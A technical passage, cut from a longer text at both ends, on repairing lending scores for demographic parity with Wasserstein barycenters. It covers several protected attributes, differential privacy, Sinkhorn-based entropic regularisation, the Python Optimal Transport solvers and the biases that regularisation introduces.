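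Retraining the model can have the same effect, because it changes the raw scores. However, the maps are easy to refit because refitting doesn't require outcomes. A lender can use last month's applicants without waiting years to see who repays.

### Several protected attributes

A lender may have to repair scores for both gender and ethnic origin. One way is to treat each combination, such as women from an ethnic minority, as a separate group. The method stays the same, but the groups shrink quickly as attributes are added, a problem that Langbridge and colleagues call dilution. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 100,000 people would have fewer than 100 in the average group.

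In *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (2024), Hu, Ratz and Charpentier proposed repairing scores for one attribute at a time. A lender, for example, first repairs the scores of men and women, then repairs the resulting scores for ethnic origin, so each step compares large groups. They state that the order does not matter and that the result is the same as repairing with one group per combination of attributes. They argue that, for one-dimensional scores, a barycenter of barycenters is the overall barycenter, provided the weights are right.

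That property holds for barycenters, but it does not apply to the sequential method, because the first step pools the scores of minority and majority women. The pooled distribution is a mixture of the two groups' distributions, not their barycenter. Computing the barycenter would require the distribution for every combination of attributes, and the sequential method was meant to avoid those small groups.

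Repairing scores for gender and ethnicity sequentially can leave gaps that would disappear if each combination of the two were treated as its own group. For example, suppose the four combinations are equally large, majority men and minority women all score 60, and minority men and majority women all score 40. Half of each gender and half of each ethnic group then score 60, so the sequential repair changes nothing and the 20-point gaps between combinations remain. Treating each combination as its own group would give everyone a score of 50.

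In the second example, there are as many women as men, and half of the women but only a quarter of the men belong to the minority. Everyone in the minority scores 40 and everyone else 60. If the lender repairs for ethnic origin first, everybody moves to 52.5 and gender needs no further repair. If the lender starts with gender and breaks ties at random, women average 53.75 and men 51.25 after both repairs.

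The method did well in Hu and colleagues' experiments by their own measure. For each attribute, they take the largest W1 distance between one group's scores and the whole population's, then add these distances. On US census income data, the sum for gender and race fell from 0.354 to 0.009. But the distance is calculated separately for each attribute, so the sum would also be zero in the first example. On a data set with 4,464 records and ten attributes, the sum after repair was still 1.05, compared with 1.59 and 3.77 for two competing methods.

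Repairing each combination of attributes separately is therefore safer when every combination has enough people. When some have too few, the sequential repair can still approximately remove the gaps for each attribute, but the lender should check the larger combinations directly.

### Attributes without natural groups

Some protected attributes, such as age or skin tone, vary continuously and must be divided into groups before the repair. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) base the groups on the model's own disparities. Their algorithm, FairGroups, divides the range of skin tones into a chosen number of intervals, searching for the boundaries that maximise the variance of the groups' acceptance rates, with each group weighted by its size. This favours intervals whose acceptance rates differ strongly but which are not tiny.

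Shilova and colleagues tested the method on about 85,000 photographs of women, with a model that predicts whether annotators labelled a face attractive. They chose this label as an illustration because it is known to be biased. They repaired the predictions group by group, using W1 instead of W2, and measured how strongly the predictions still depended on skin tone, with a measure that is zero when the two are independent and at most one.

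| Groups used for the repair | Dependence on skin tone |
|---|---|
| No repair | 0.126 |
| Fitzpatrick scale, six standard skin types | 0.095 |
| FairGroups | 0.039 |

Accuracy fell by about one percentage point with either set of groups. FairGroups also produced similar boundaries on a second collection of photographs, but this test used the same model, and a different model could require different groups.

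Dividing skin tone into intervals has two weaknesses. People just either side of a boundary have almost the same skin tone, but their scores go through different maps. Within an interval, all scores go through the same map, so a trend in scores from the lighter to the darker end remains. Narrower intervals reduce both problems but leave fewer people for estimating each map.

### Repair that protects the people in the sample

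The plug-in method stores sorted lists of real people's scores, so anyone who can query the finished maps may learn something about those people. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that limits this risk. It satisfies differential privacy, which means that replacing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^η. A smaller η, called the privacy budget, gives stronger protection.

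The method divides the score range into k bins and counts the members of each group in each bin. It adds random noise to every count, adjusts the noisy counts to form valid distributions, and computes the barycenter and transport plans from those distributions. On average, the noise raises or lowers each count by about 2/η people. With a few dozen bins, an ordinary linear program can find the barycenter, so the method does not need entropic regularisation on this fixed grid.

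For m groups and n people, and leaving out logarithmic factors and the model's own error, the extra squared error is at most of the order

√(km/n) + km/(nη) + 1/k.

The three terms come from sampling, privacy noise and rounding scores to bins. If the privacy noise is small, the best number of bins is on the order of n^(1/3), which balances the sampling and rounding terms. The bound on the parity gap has no rounding term, so using fewer bins always improves that bound. With a single bin, everyone gets the same score, so the parity gap is zero but the scores can't be used to tell people apart.

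Xian and colleagues tested the method on the crime data and on the grades of about 22,000 law school applicants in four racial groups. The smallest groups had 679 and 628 members in the data used for fitting. Adding privacy had little effect on the results until the privacy budget fell to 0.1 or the number of bins became very large. The noise averages two people per bin at a budget of 1 and 20 at a budget of 0.1. With 36 bins, the smallest law school group has only about 17 people per bin, so at the lower budget the noise is as large as the counts. The noise therefore affects small groups most, as sampling error does. Tuning k on the same people's data can also leak information.

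## Computing the barycenter with entropic regularisation

When each person has a single score, sorting is enough to compute the barycenter exactly, whereas a regularised method could only approximate it. Entropic regularisation is useful for scores with several components, for gradient-based training, and for histograms, which give the share of each group at each point of a fixed grid. On a small grid, regularisation is optional because an ordinary linear program can find the barycenter.

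### The size of the exact problem

Suppose m groups share a grid of n points. Let p_s be the histogram of group s, C_ij the squared distance between grid points i and j, and γ_s the transport plan for group s. Lin, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-Support Wasserstein Barycenters*, state the exact problem as a linear program:

minimise Σ_s w_s Σ_ij C_ij γ_s,ij over nonnegative plans γ_1, …, γ_m, such that

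- Σ_j γ_s,ij = p_s,i for every group s and grid point i;
- Σ_i γ_s,ij is the same in every group, for every grid point j.

The first condition makes each plan start from its group's histogram. The second makes all the plans end at the same histogram, which is the barycenter on the grid.

The program has mn² variables and 2mn − n constraints. For two groups with whole-number scores from 0 to 100, that is 20,402 variables and 303 constraints, which an ordinary solver handles easily. If each person has two such scores, the grid has 10,201 points and the program has about 208 million variables. A third score raises the number of variables to about two trillion.

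With two groups, the program is a network flow problem, for which fast specialised algorithms exist. Lin and colleagues proved that with three or more groups and three or more grid points, its standard form is not in general a network flow problem, which is one reason to look for a different formulation.

A grid also restricts where the barycenter can have mass. Without a grid, each point of the barycenter is the weighted average of one member from every group. The exact problem has a variable for every such combination, which makes n^m variables for m groups of n people. Two groups of 1,000 people give a million variables, and five groups of that size give 10^15.

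*Wasserstein barycenters can be computed in polynomial time in fixed dimension* (Altschuler and Boix-Adserà, 2020) avoids listing all these combinations by solving the dual problem, which has only mn variables but one constraint for each combination. A solver can handle this many constraints if it can quickly find one that its current solution violates. The paper's method finds one by dividing the space of scores into cells within which the best member of each group stays the same. The running time is (mn)^d times a polynomial, where d is the number of score components, so it is polynomial for any fixed d. The resulting barycenter has at most mn − m + 1 points.

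The exponent d can't be removed in general. *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute* (2021), by the same two authors, proves that no algorithm can compute the barycenter in time polynomial in the number of people, groups and components together, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The proof starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether a network contains m points that are all linked to one another, and turns it into a barycenter problem. Each group gets a copy of all the network's points, and each point becomes a vector with one component per link, equal to 1 if the point is at an end of that link and 0 otherwise. Two linked points share a 1, which makes their vectors closer. (The full proof adds components that stop several groups from choosing the same point.) An algorithm that found the combination of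 one vector per group whose vectors are closest together would then reveal whether the m linked points exist.

Under a slightly stronger assumption, approximating the barycenter to arbitrary accuracy is also hard. But a cruder approximation can be computed in polynomial time by restricting the barycenter to points where some group already has members. Its weighted sum of squared distances is at most twice the optimum.

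These hardness results have limited relevance to score repair, because the problem is hard only when the number of groups and the number of score components both grow. If the number of groups m is fixed, n^m is polynomial in n. With two groups, one optimal plan between them is enough, since the barycenter places each matched pair at its weighted average. A lender with two groups and three score components faces a large but tractable problem, and the practical reason to regularise it is speed.

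### Adding entropy to the transport problem

Start with one group's histogram p and a fixed target q. The regularised problem is to

minimise Σ_ij C_ij γ_ij + ε Σ_ij γ_ij (ln γ_ij − 1)

over plans with row sums p and column sums q. The second sum is the negative of the plan's entropy, which is high when the plan spreads people over many pairs of old and new scores. A larger ε therefore gives a more diffuse plan. Like C, ε is in squared points, so ε = 1 on a scale from 0 to 100 is equivalent to 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

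The entropy term gives the solution a simple form. Introduce a multiplier a_i for each row constraint and b_j for each column constraint, and set the derivative with respect to γ_ij to zero:

C_ij + ε ln γ_ij − a_i − b_j = 0.

Solving for γ_ij gives

γ_ij = u_i K_ij v_j, with K_ij = exp(−C_ij/ε), u_i = exp(a_i/ε) and v_j = exp(b_j/ε).

The plan is thus the fixed kernel matrix K with its rows scaled by one vector and its columns by another. This reduces the unknowns from n² entries to 2n scaling factors. The objective is strictly convex, so the optimal plan is unique.

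The constraints determine the factors. Row i of the plan sums to u_i (Kv)_i, which must equal p_i, and column j sums to v_j (Kᵀu)_j, which must equal q_j. Sinkhorn's algorithm starts with every v_j equal to 1 and alternates between the two conditions:

u = p / (Kv), then v = q / (Kᵀu),

where the division is entry by entry. The first step corrects the rows but disturbs the columns. The second corrects the columns and disturbs the rows, but by less than before, and the process converges.

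Peyré (2026), in *Robust Sublinear Convergence Rates for Iterative Bregman Projections*, traces this scaling method to a 1912 work by Yule. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, popularised it for large transport problems and found it several orders of magnitude faster than the exact solvers of the time. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) proved that, for a given accuracy, the method's running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the cost matrix.

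Regularisation speeds up the computation but blurs the plan. An optimal plan for the exact problem needs at most 2n − 1 nonzero entries, but every entry of K is positive, so the regularised plan sends some people from every occupied score to every score in the target. Suppose half of a group scores 0 and half scores 1, and the target is the same distribution. The exact plan moves nobody, but the regularised plan moves 0.005% of the group when ε = 0.1 and 27% when ε = 1.

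### From one plan to a barycenter

In a barycenter problem, the target q is also unknown. In *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems*, Benamou, Carlier and colleagues (2014) compute the entropic barycenter by minimising the weighted sum of the groups' regularised transport costs over all histograms q.

Their method treats Sinkhorn's algorithm as a series of projections. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one table of positive numbers is from another. Up to a constant, the regularised cost of a plan is ε times its divergence from K, so the solution is the table closest to K that has the right row and column sums. Each step of the algorithm is a Bregman projection, which replaces the current table with the closest one that has either the right row sums or the right column sums.

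For a barycenter there is one table per group. The first condition is that each table's row sums equal its group's histogram. The second is that all the tables have the same column sums. To find the closest tables that satisfy the second condition, let r_s be the current column sums in group s. For any common target q, the closest table multiplies column j by q_j/r_s,j. The weighted divergence from the current tables is then

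Σ_s w_s Σ_j [q_j ln(q_j/r_s,j) − q_j + r_s,j].

Its derivative with respect to q_j is Σ_s w_s ln(q_j/r_s,j), which is zero when ln q_j = Σ_s w_s ln r_s,j. The best common target is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the groups' column sums.

1. Set every entry of v_s to 1 for each group s.
2. Scale each group's rows to its own histogram: u_s = p_s / (Kv_s).
3. Compute each group's column sums: r_s = v_s × (Kᵀu_s), entry by entry.
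4. Take the weighted geometric mean: q = Π_s r_s^(w_s).
5. Scale each group's columns to q: v_s = q / (Kᵀu_s).
6. Repeat from step 2 until the groups' column sums agree.

Kroshnin, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Complexity of Approximating Wasserstein Barycenter* that the original description of the algorithm contains misprints. Their version, written in logarithms, agrees with these steps.

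### An example with three scores

Suppose the only possible scores are 0, 1 and 2. Group 1 has the histogram (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and group 2 has (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The groups have equal weights, the cost is the squared distance, and ε = 1. The kernel is then

| | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| from 1 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.368 |
| from 2 | 0.018 | 0.368 | 1 |

Its rows sum to 1.386, 1.736 and 1.386. Dividing group 1's histogram by these sums gives u_1 = (0.433, 0.173, 0.072), and the column sums of the scaled table are (0.498, 0.359, 0.144). Group 2 is the mirror image of group 1, so its column sums are (0.144, 0.359, 0.498). The geometric mean of 0.498 and 0.144 is 0.267, so the first estimate of the barycenter is (0.267, 0.359, 0.267).

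| Pass | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.359 | 0.267 | 0.893 |
| 2 | 0.283 | 0.411 | 0.283 | 0.978 |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.428 | 0.284 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 0.281 | 0.437 | 0.281 | 1.000 |
| Limit | 0.281 | 0.438 | 0.281 | 1.000 |

The early estimates add up to less than 1 because the geometric mean of two different numbers is smaller than their ordinary average. The shortfall disappears as the groups' column sums become equal.

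The exact problem on this grid has many solutions. Between the 10% and 40% ranks, group 1 scores 0 and group 2 scores 1. The ideal target there is 0.5, but the grid offers only 0 and 1. They are equally good, since either choice moves one group by a point and leaves the other in place. Any part of this 30% can therefore go to 0 and the rest to 1. The same is true of 1 and 2 between the 60% and 90% ranks. The solutions are all the histograms

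(0.1 + x, 0.8 − x − y, 0.1 + y), with x and y each between 0 and 0.3.

The barycenters on the grid range from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and all have a weighted sum of squared distances of 0.5. Some are lopsided, such as (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which has an average of 0.7 although the two groups' scores average 1 overall. Without the grid, the barycenter is unique, and placing some of its mass at 0.5 and 1.5 reduces the sum to 0.35.

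The simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programs, would return one of the four corners of this set, where x and y are each 0 or 0.3, and the choice of corner would depend on details of the software. Regularisation removes the ambiguity. Benamou and colleagues note that for ordinary transport, the regularised plan approaches the exact solution with the highest entropy as ε shrinks. By the same reasoning, the barycenter here approaches (4/15, 7/15, 4/15), or about (0.267, 0.467, 0.267).

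The limit for ε = 1 in the table also happens to be an exact solution, with x and y both about 0.18, but its plans are not optimal. In group 1, 44% of the people who score 0 stay at 0, 49% move to 1 and 7% move to 2. An exact plan to the same target would move nobody from 0 to 2. The average squared movement is 0.64 under the regularised plan and 0.5 under the exact one.

### Speed, and failure at small ε

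Each pass multiplies the kernel by two vectors per group, which takes about 2mn² multiplications, or about 41,000 multiplications for two groups and 101 scores. The groups' calculations are independent until the geometric mean combines their results, so they can run in parallel up to that point.

When the scores have two components and lie on a regular grid, the squared distance is a sum over the components, so the kernel is a product of two one-dimensional kernels. A program can apply these one after the other. On a grid of 101 by 101 points, this reduces each multiplication by the kernel from about 104 million operations to about 2 million.

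The number of passes depends on ε. Peyré divides the known bounds for Sinkhorn-type methods into two families. In the first, each pass multiplies the error by a constant factor of the order of 1 − exp(−C_max/ε), where C_max is the largest cost. If the factor were exactly this size, halving the error would take about 15,000 passes when C_max/ε is 10 and about 340 million when it is 20.

The second family bounds the error in the optimal cost rather than in the plan. After k passes, this error is at most of the order of C_max²/(εk). This bound falls more slowly in the long run than those in the first family, but halving ε only doubles the number of passes needed for a given accuracy. Peyré gives a general method for proving such bounds for other regularised linear programs.

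Both are worst-case bounds, and actual convergence can be much faster. In the three-score example, C_max/ε is 4 and the first formula gives a factor of 0.98, but each pass shrinks the error to about 0.39 of its previous size.

Kroshnin and colleagues proved a bound of the second kind for approximating the exact barycenter, which is usually the aim, rather than the regularised one. Coming within δ of the lowest possible weighted transport cost requires ε to be proportional to δ, so a smaller δ requires both a smaller ε and a more precise solution. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total time grows like mn²/δ², so halving δ roughly quadruples it. Lin and colleagues' faster variant needs time of order mn^(7/3)/δ^(4/3). Ignoring constants, this bound is better when n is less than 1/δ², for example on grids of fewer than 10,000 points if δ is 0.01.

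A small ε can also make the calculation fail. In standard double-precision arithmetic, exp(−x) rounds to zero once x exceeds about 745. Suppose the lender in the running example wants the transport cost accurate to one squared point, on a grid of whole-number scores. Peyré's rule sets ε to the permitted error divided by twice the logarithm of the number of entries in the plan, which gives about 0.054. Every kernel entry with a cost above 40 then becomes zero, so the plans can't move anyone by more than about 6 points. But the groups' averages are 60 and 45, and they would not meet even if everyone moved 6 points towards the other group. The iterations break down because the groups have no common target within reach.

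The remedy is to store the logarithms of the scaling factors. The algorithm then needs the logarithm of (Kv)_i, which is

ln Σ_j exp((b_j − C_ij)/ε).

Before taking exponentials, the program subtracts the largest exponent from all of them, then adds it back after taking the logarithm. The largest term in the sum becomes exp(0) = 1, so the sum can't round to zero. This takes more computation than reusing a stored kernel, because every pass must compute about 2n² exponentials per group, n² for each of the two multiplications by the kernel.

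Benamou and colleagues point out that working with logarithms prevents underflow but not slow convergence, and they recommend the method only where some smoothing is acceptable. To approach the exact solution without a tiny ε, Kroshnin and colleagues suggest solving a series of regularised problems, each of which penalises distance from the previous plan instead of low entropy. The reference plan improves at every stage, so the penalty pulls the solution less strongly towards a diffuse plan.

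### The solver in Python Optimal Transport

The free library Python Optimal Transport implements this algorithm as `ot.bregman.barycenter`. PythonOT's *Solvers related to Bregman projections for entropic regularized OT* lists the function's settings.

| Setting | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `A` | the histograms, one column per group | none |
| `M` | the cost matrix C | none |
| `reg` | the regularisation strength ε | none |
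| `weights` | the groups' weights | equal |
| `method` | `sinkhorn`, `sinkhorn_stabilized` or `sinkhorn_log` | `sinkhorn` |
| `numItermax` | the largest number of passes | 10,000 |
| `stopThr` | the error at which the solver stops | 0.0001 |

The default weights are unsuitable for most score repair. Repair is most accurate when it weights each group by its share of the population, so the user has to supply those shares.

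The choice of method also matters when the weights are unequal, because the default method in *Source code for ot.bregman._barycenter*, by Flamary, Courty and colleagues, then generally converges to an incorrect histogram. The method starts from scaling vectors computed with an unweighted geometric mean. Later passes use the weights but never change the weighted product of the scaling vectors, which must be constant across the grid for the answer to be correct. The starting vectors satisfy this condition when the weights are equal, but generally do not when they are unequal.

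In the three-score example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the correct entropic barycenter is (0.362, 0.423, 0.215), but the default method gives (0.316, 0.433, 0.251). The discrepancy shrinks as ε decreases. The `sinkhorn_log` method is the safer choice for repair because it starts from vectors that satisfy the condition for any weights and avoids underflow. It accepts NumPy and PyTorch arrays but does not yet work with JAX or TensorFlow arrays.

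The default method and `sinkhorn_log` check for convergence every ten passes. At each grid point they take the standard deviation of the groups' column sums, and they stop when these standard deviations add up to less than `stopThr`. If they reach the maximum number of passes first, the user gets a warning with advice to allow more passes or increase `reg`. Allowing more passes is the better first response, because increasing `reg` removes the warning by changing the problem being solved.

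For two-dimensional grids, `convolutional_barycenter2d` computes the barycenter without a cost matrix. `free_support_sinkhorn_barycenter` needs no grid. It starts from a chosen number of points with fixed weights and repeatedly moves each point to the average of the locations that the groups' regularised plans connect it to.

All these functions return only the target, so the lender still has to compute the repaired scores. For a single score, the lender can look up each person's rank in the target's quantile function, as before. For vectors, the lender can run Sinkhorn's algorithm again between each group and the target to get a transport plan, but must then turn that plan into a rule for individual people.

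### Transport costs as training penalties

A developer can also add a transport cost to the model's training loss to penalise differences between groups. Training usually uses the gradient of the loss to decide how to adjust the model's parameters, but exact transport costs don't always have a gradient. Suppose a group's two members score x and 50, and the target scores are 40 and 60. If x is just below 50, it is matched to 40, and the average squared movement rises by about 10 for each point added to x. If x is just above 50, it is matched to 60, and the average falls at about the same rate. The transport cost therefore has no gradient at x = 50.

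With regularisation, the plan shifts gradually from one pairing to the other, so the slope changes smoothly. The solution also gives derivatives without further computation. For instance, if the penalty depends on a histogram p, its derivative with respect to p_i is the multiplier a_i = ε ln u_i, up to a constant that is the same for every i.

*Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) uses regularisation in this way, but it moves scores between people, whereas a barycenter repair moves people between scores. The transport cost of a move is the distance between the two people's features, and the penalty is the lowest transport cost at which the current scores can become fair. Moving part of a score between two similar applicants adds little to the penalty, so the penalty is largest when the scores can become fair only through moves between very different people.

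Entropic regularisation complicates this, because the regularised cost may not be zero even when the scores are already fair. Buyl and De Bie therefore subtract the cost of a similar problem that allows whatever unfairness the scores already have, so that the difference is zero for fair scores.

Their fairness condition requires only equal average scores across groups, which is weaker than demographic parity as defined here. But it can handle several protected attributes at once, as well as continuous ones such as age.

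They trained logistic regressions on four data sets, using ten random train-test splits of each. When the goal was equal average scores, their penalty gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness as two simpler penalties: a direct penalty on the gap in averages and Jiang and colleagues' barycenter penalty. It did better on two of the data sets when the averages had to agree separately among people with the same true outcome. For demographic parity, the experiments support the method's flexibility but don't show a gain in accuracy.

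With one score per person, training doesn't need regularisation either. Le (2026), in *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives*, studies the penalty that comes directly from sorting. For two groups with N members each, it is

(1/2N) Σ_i (s_A,(i) − s_B,(i))²,

where s_A,(i) is the i-th lowest score in group A and s_B,(i) the i-th lowest in group B. This is half the squared W2 distance between the two samples. The unfairness U of two groups is w_A w_B times the squared distance, so reducing the penalty reduces U in proportion.

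To compute a training step, the developer sorts both groups, pairs equal ranks and differentiates as if the pairs were fixed. Where two members of a group are tied, the result is a subgradient, which at a jump like the one above may be any slope between 10 and −10. Le proved that as the samples grow, these subgradients approach those of the penalty for the whole population. So if training on a large sample settles at some point, training on the whole population could settle close to it. The model there need not be the best one, and the theorem doesn't give the sample size required.

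Groups of different sizes only require a finer division of the ranks. Suppose group A has scores of 40 and 60 and group B has 30, 45 and 60. Group A's score changes at rank 1/2, and group B's at ranks 1/3 and 2/3. The penalty compares 40 with 30 over the first third of the ranks, 40 with 45 over the next sixth, 60 with 45 over the next sixth, and 60 with 60 over the last third. The average squared difference is 75.

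The theorem requires a model whose scores vary smoothly with its parameters. This excludes neural networks with the common ReLU activation function, which has a kink at zero. The theorem also excludes penalties based on W1, such as Jiang and colleagues', because the absolute difference has a kink where two scores are equal. Le constructs small examples with a non-smooth cost and a non-smooth model in which the sample penalty keeps producing a false local minimum, where training could get stuck. These examples do not show that W1 penalties fail in practice, but a developer who wants the guarantee should use squared differences and a smooth model.

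## How regularisation distorts the repaired scores

Entropic regularisation can change the target distribution and, separately, the map that takes each group to it. An error in the target reduces accuracy but not parity if the maps are exact, because every group still gets the same distribution. Errors in the maps can leave the groups with different distributions. If each person has only one score, sorting the scores avoids both errors.

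### A target that is too wide or too narrow

The target error is easiest to see with a single group, whose barycenter should be its own distribution. The regularised problem balances transport cost against entropy, and with only one group the target distribution is unconstrained. The solution therefore spreads each person's raw score x over values y in proportion to the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/ε), a normal curve with variance ε/2. The resulting target is the group's own distribution with added noise of variance ε/2.

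The same happens with several groups if their scores are normal with a common variance σ². The target's mean is the weighted average of the groups' means, as before, so only its variance v is in question. Let c be the covariance between raw and new scores under a group's plan. Apart from the shift in the mean, the average squared movement is σ² + v − 2c, and the entropy of a normal plan is ½ ln(σ²v − c²) plus a constant. The problem is therefore to minimise

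v − 2c − (ε/2) ln(σ²v − c²).

Setting the derivatives with respect to c and v to zero gives

σ²v − c² = εc/2 and σ²v − c² = εσ²/2.

Hence c = σ² and v = σ² + ε/2.

Some authors use a different entropy term. The one above measures how far the plan is from a uniform spread over all pairs of old and new scores. The alternative measures how far it is from the product of the marginals, which is the plan that gives out new scores independently of raw ones. For a fixed target, both terms lead to the same plan. When the target is unknown, the product reference adds (ε/2) ln v to the objective, which favours a narrow target. The condition for c stays the same, and the condition for v becomes

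1 + ε/(2v) = σ²/c.

The solution is c = v = σ² − ε/2, so the raw scores now look like the target with noise added, instead of the other way round. If ε is 2σ² or more, the target collapses to a single point.

These calculations assume that the target is normal. Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort (2020), in *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters*, proved that it is, and also covered groups with different variances. The target's standard deviation S then solves

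Σ_s w_s √(ε²/4 + 4σ_s²S²) = 2S² − ε/2

for the uniform reference, and the same equation with + ε/2 on the right for the product reference.

In the running example, the raw scores have standard deviations of 10 in group A and 15 in group B, and the exact barycenter is N(55.5, 11.5²). At ε = 100 (or 0.01 if a program divides all costs by their maximum of 10,000), the uniform reference, which the standard grid algorithm uses, raises the target's standard deviation from 11.5 to about 13.5. The product reference lowers it to about 9.1.

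Exact maps to the widened target still produce demographic parity, but they raise the average squared change from 52.5 to about 56.5. They also raise the share of each group that passes a threshold of 75 from 4.5% to 7.4%.

### Debiased barycenters

Both biases arise because the regularised cost of moving a distribution onto itself is not the lowest possible cost. Some other distribution, wider or narrower, is cheaper to reach. Janati and colleagues therefore replace the regularised cost OT_ε with the Sinkhorn divergence,

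S_ε(μ, ν) = OT_ε(μ, ν) − ½ OT_ε(μ, μ) − ½ OT_ε(ν, ν),

which subtracts the cost of moving each distribution onto itself. The result is the same for either reference.

For normal groups with equal variances, the debiased barycenter has exactly the right variance, whatever the value of ε. With unequal variances a small error remains, and S solves

Σ_s w_s √(ε²/4 + 4σ_s²S²) = √(ε²/4 + 4S⁴).

In the running example, this gives S = 11.51 at ε = 100. As ε grows without limit, S approaches 11.73, the square root of the groups' average variance.

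The algorithm adds one vector, d, to the ordinary one. Its entries all start at 1. With K the kernel matrix and u_s the row scaling for group s, each pass estimates the target as

q = d × Π_s (Kᵀu_s)^(w_s).

After scaling the columns to q as usual, it updates the correction:

d = √(d × q / (Kd)).

If d stayed at 1, this would be the ordinary algorithm. When the iterations converge, d × (Kd) = q, so d is the scaling vector of the regularised plan from q to itself. Updating d adds one multiplication by the kernel per pass, while the rest of the algorithm needs two per group.

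Janati and colleagues tested the method on images. The debiased barycenter of ten pictures of nested ellipses was sharp, while the ordinary one was blurred, and the two took about equally long to compute. They also represented each of 450 images of handwritten digits by the weights at which a barycenter of 50 other images best reproduced it, and trained a classifier on those weights. The classifier was more accurate with debiased barycenters, and its accuracy depended less on ε. These experiments did not use scores, but the formulas for normal distributions apply to scores directly.

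They could not prove that the algorithm converges. Python Optimal Transport includes it as `barycenter_debiased`. Flamary and colleagues warn in a code comment that the error does not fall steadily, so the function always runs more than 20 passes. Unlike the library's default method for ordinary barycenters, this function rebuilds its scaling vectors from the weights at every pass, so unequal weights cause no error.

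### Regularising the target as well

Chizat (2023), in *Doubly Regularized Entropic Wasserstein Barycenters*, takes another route to an almost unbiased target. The product reference makes the target too narrow, so Chizat adds a second entropy term that rewards a wide target. In the units used here, an outer strength of ε reproduces the ordinary entropic barycenter, with its widening bias, and a strength of zero leaves the narrowing bias. Halfway between, at ε/2, the two biases nearly cancel. (Chizat's cost is half the squared distance, so the strengths in that paper are half of these.)

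Chizat proved that, for smooth distributions, this choice keeps the weighted sum of squared distances within order ε² of its minimum, compared with order ε for other choices. If each group's scores are normal with the same variance σ², the target's variance is about σ² + ε²/(16σ²).

| Target in the running example, ε = 100 | Standard deviation | Average squared change with exact maps |
|---|---|---|
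| Exact barycenter | 11.5 | 52.5 |
| Uniform reference | 13.5 | 56.5 |
| Product reference | 9.1 | 58.3 |
| Debiased | 11.5 | 52.5 |
| Doubly regularised, outer strength ε/2 | 11.7 | 52.5 |

The cancellation depends on the score distributions being smooth. If everyone in A scored 60 and everyone in B scored 45, the exact barycenter would be the single point 55.5, but the doubly regularised one would have a standard deviation of 5 at ε = 100. Scores from a model that produces only a few distinct values are closer to this case than to a normal distribution.

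Chizat proved that the doubly regularised barycenter is unique and changes little when the groups' distributions change slightly, and noted that little is known about either property for the debiased barycenter. *Computational Guarantees for Doubly Entropic Wasserstein Barycenters via Damped Sinkhorn Iterations* (Chizat and Vaškevičius, 2023) gave the first algorithm with a convergence guarantee at the halfway setting. At this setting, the algorithm takes only half of each Sinkhorn step. In the paper's experiments, full steps diverged when the outer strength was below the halfway value.

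Pan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Newton Method for Fixed-Support Doubly Entropic Wasserstein Barycenter*, address the slow convergence at small ε by starting with an ordinary solver and then switching to Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the objective to take better steps. At small ε most entries of the transport plans are close to zero, and their sparse version ignores these entries when calculating the curvature. It converged faster than the leading alternatives on synthetic and real data.

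For scores on a modest grid, the debiased barycenter is the practical choice because a standard library already implements it and its convergence is easy to check.

### Turning a plan into a map

A regularised plan sends each raw score to many new ones. To give each person a single repaired score, one can take the average of the destinations, which is the barycentric projection:

T(x) = E[new score | raw score = x].

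*Rates of Estimation of Optimal Transport Maps using Plug-in Estimators* (2021) points out that this projection need not be a transport map, so the projected scores need not follow the target distribution. They are less spread out than the target because averaging removes the variation among people with the same raw score.

For normal distributions, the loss has a simple formula. Janati, Peyré and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Optimal Transport between Unbalanced Gaussian Measures has a Closed Form*, proved that the regularised plan between two normal distributions is itself normal. If the group has standard deviation a and the target b, the condition for c derived above becomes c² + (ε/2)c = a²b², with the solution

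c = −ε/4 + √(ε²/16 + a²b²).

The projection is a straight line with slope c/a², so the projected scores have standard deviation c/a, which is less than b whenever ε is positive. For small ε it is about b − ε/(4a), so a narrow group loses more spread than a wide one, and this difference breaks parity.

Suppose the lender projects both groups onto the exact barycenter at ε = 100.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
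| Covariance c | 92.7 | 149.3 |
| Slope of the projection | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Slope of the exact map | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation after projection | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Share above 75.5 after projection | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Share above 75.5 after exact repair | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Both groups average 55.5, and their acceptance rates differ by at most about 1.7 percentage points at any threshold. But at a threshold of 75.5, A's acceptance rate is 0.70 times B's, which would fail the four-fifths rule. Before the repair, 6.1% of A and 2.1% of B scored above 75.5. The projection brought the rates closer almost entirely by lowering A's, whereas the exact repair would have nearly doubled B's.

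A lender who computes an ordinary entropic barycenter and then projects onto it makes both errors, which partly offset each other. The widened target has a standard deviation of 13.5, and projection reduces this to 11.2 in A and 11.9 in B. The average looks about right, but 3.8% of A and 4.7% of B pass a cutoff of 75.5. If the groups had equal spreads, the errors would cancel completely, so a test on two similar groups would not detect the problem.

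With one score per person, the projection error is easy to remove. The projection never reverses the order of two people in the same group, so the lender can discard the projected values and look up each person's rank in the target's quantile function, which recovers the exact map. Vectors of scores have no such ranks, so the projection is worth considering for them.

The projection as defined applies only to raw scores in the sample. *Entropic estimation of optimal transport maps* (2021) extends it to new people. For a new raw score x, the formula is

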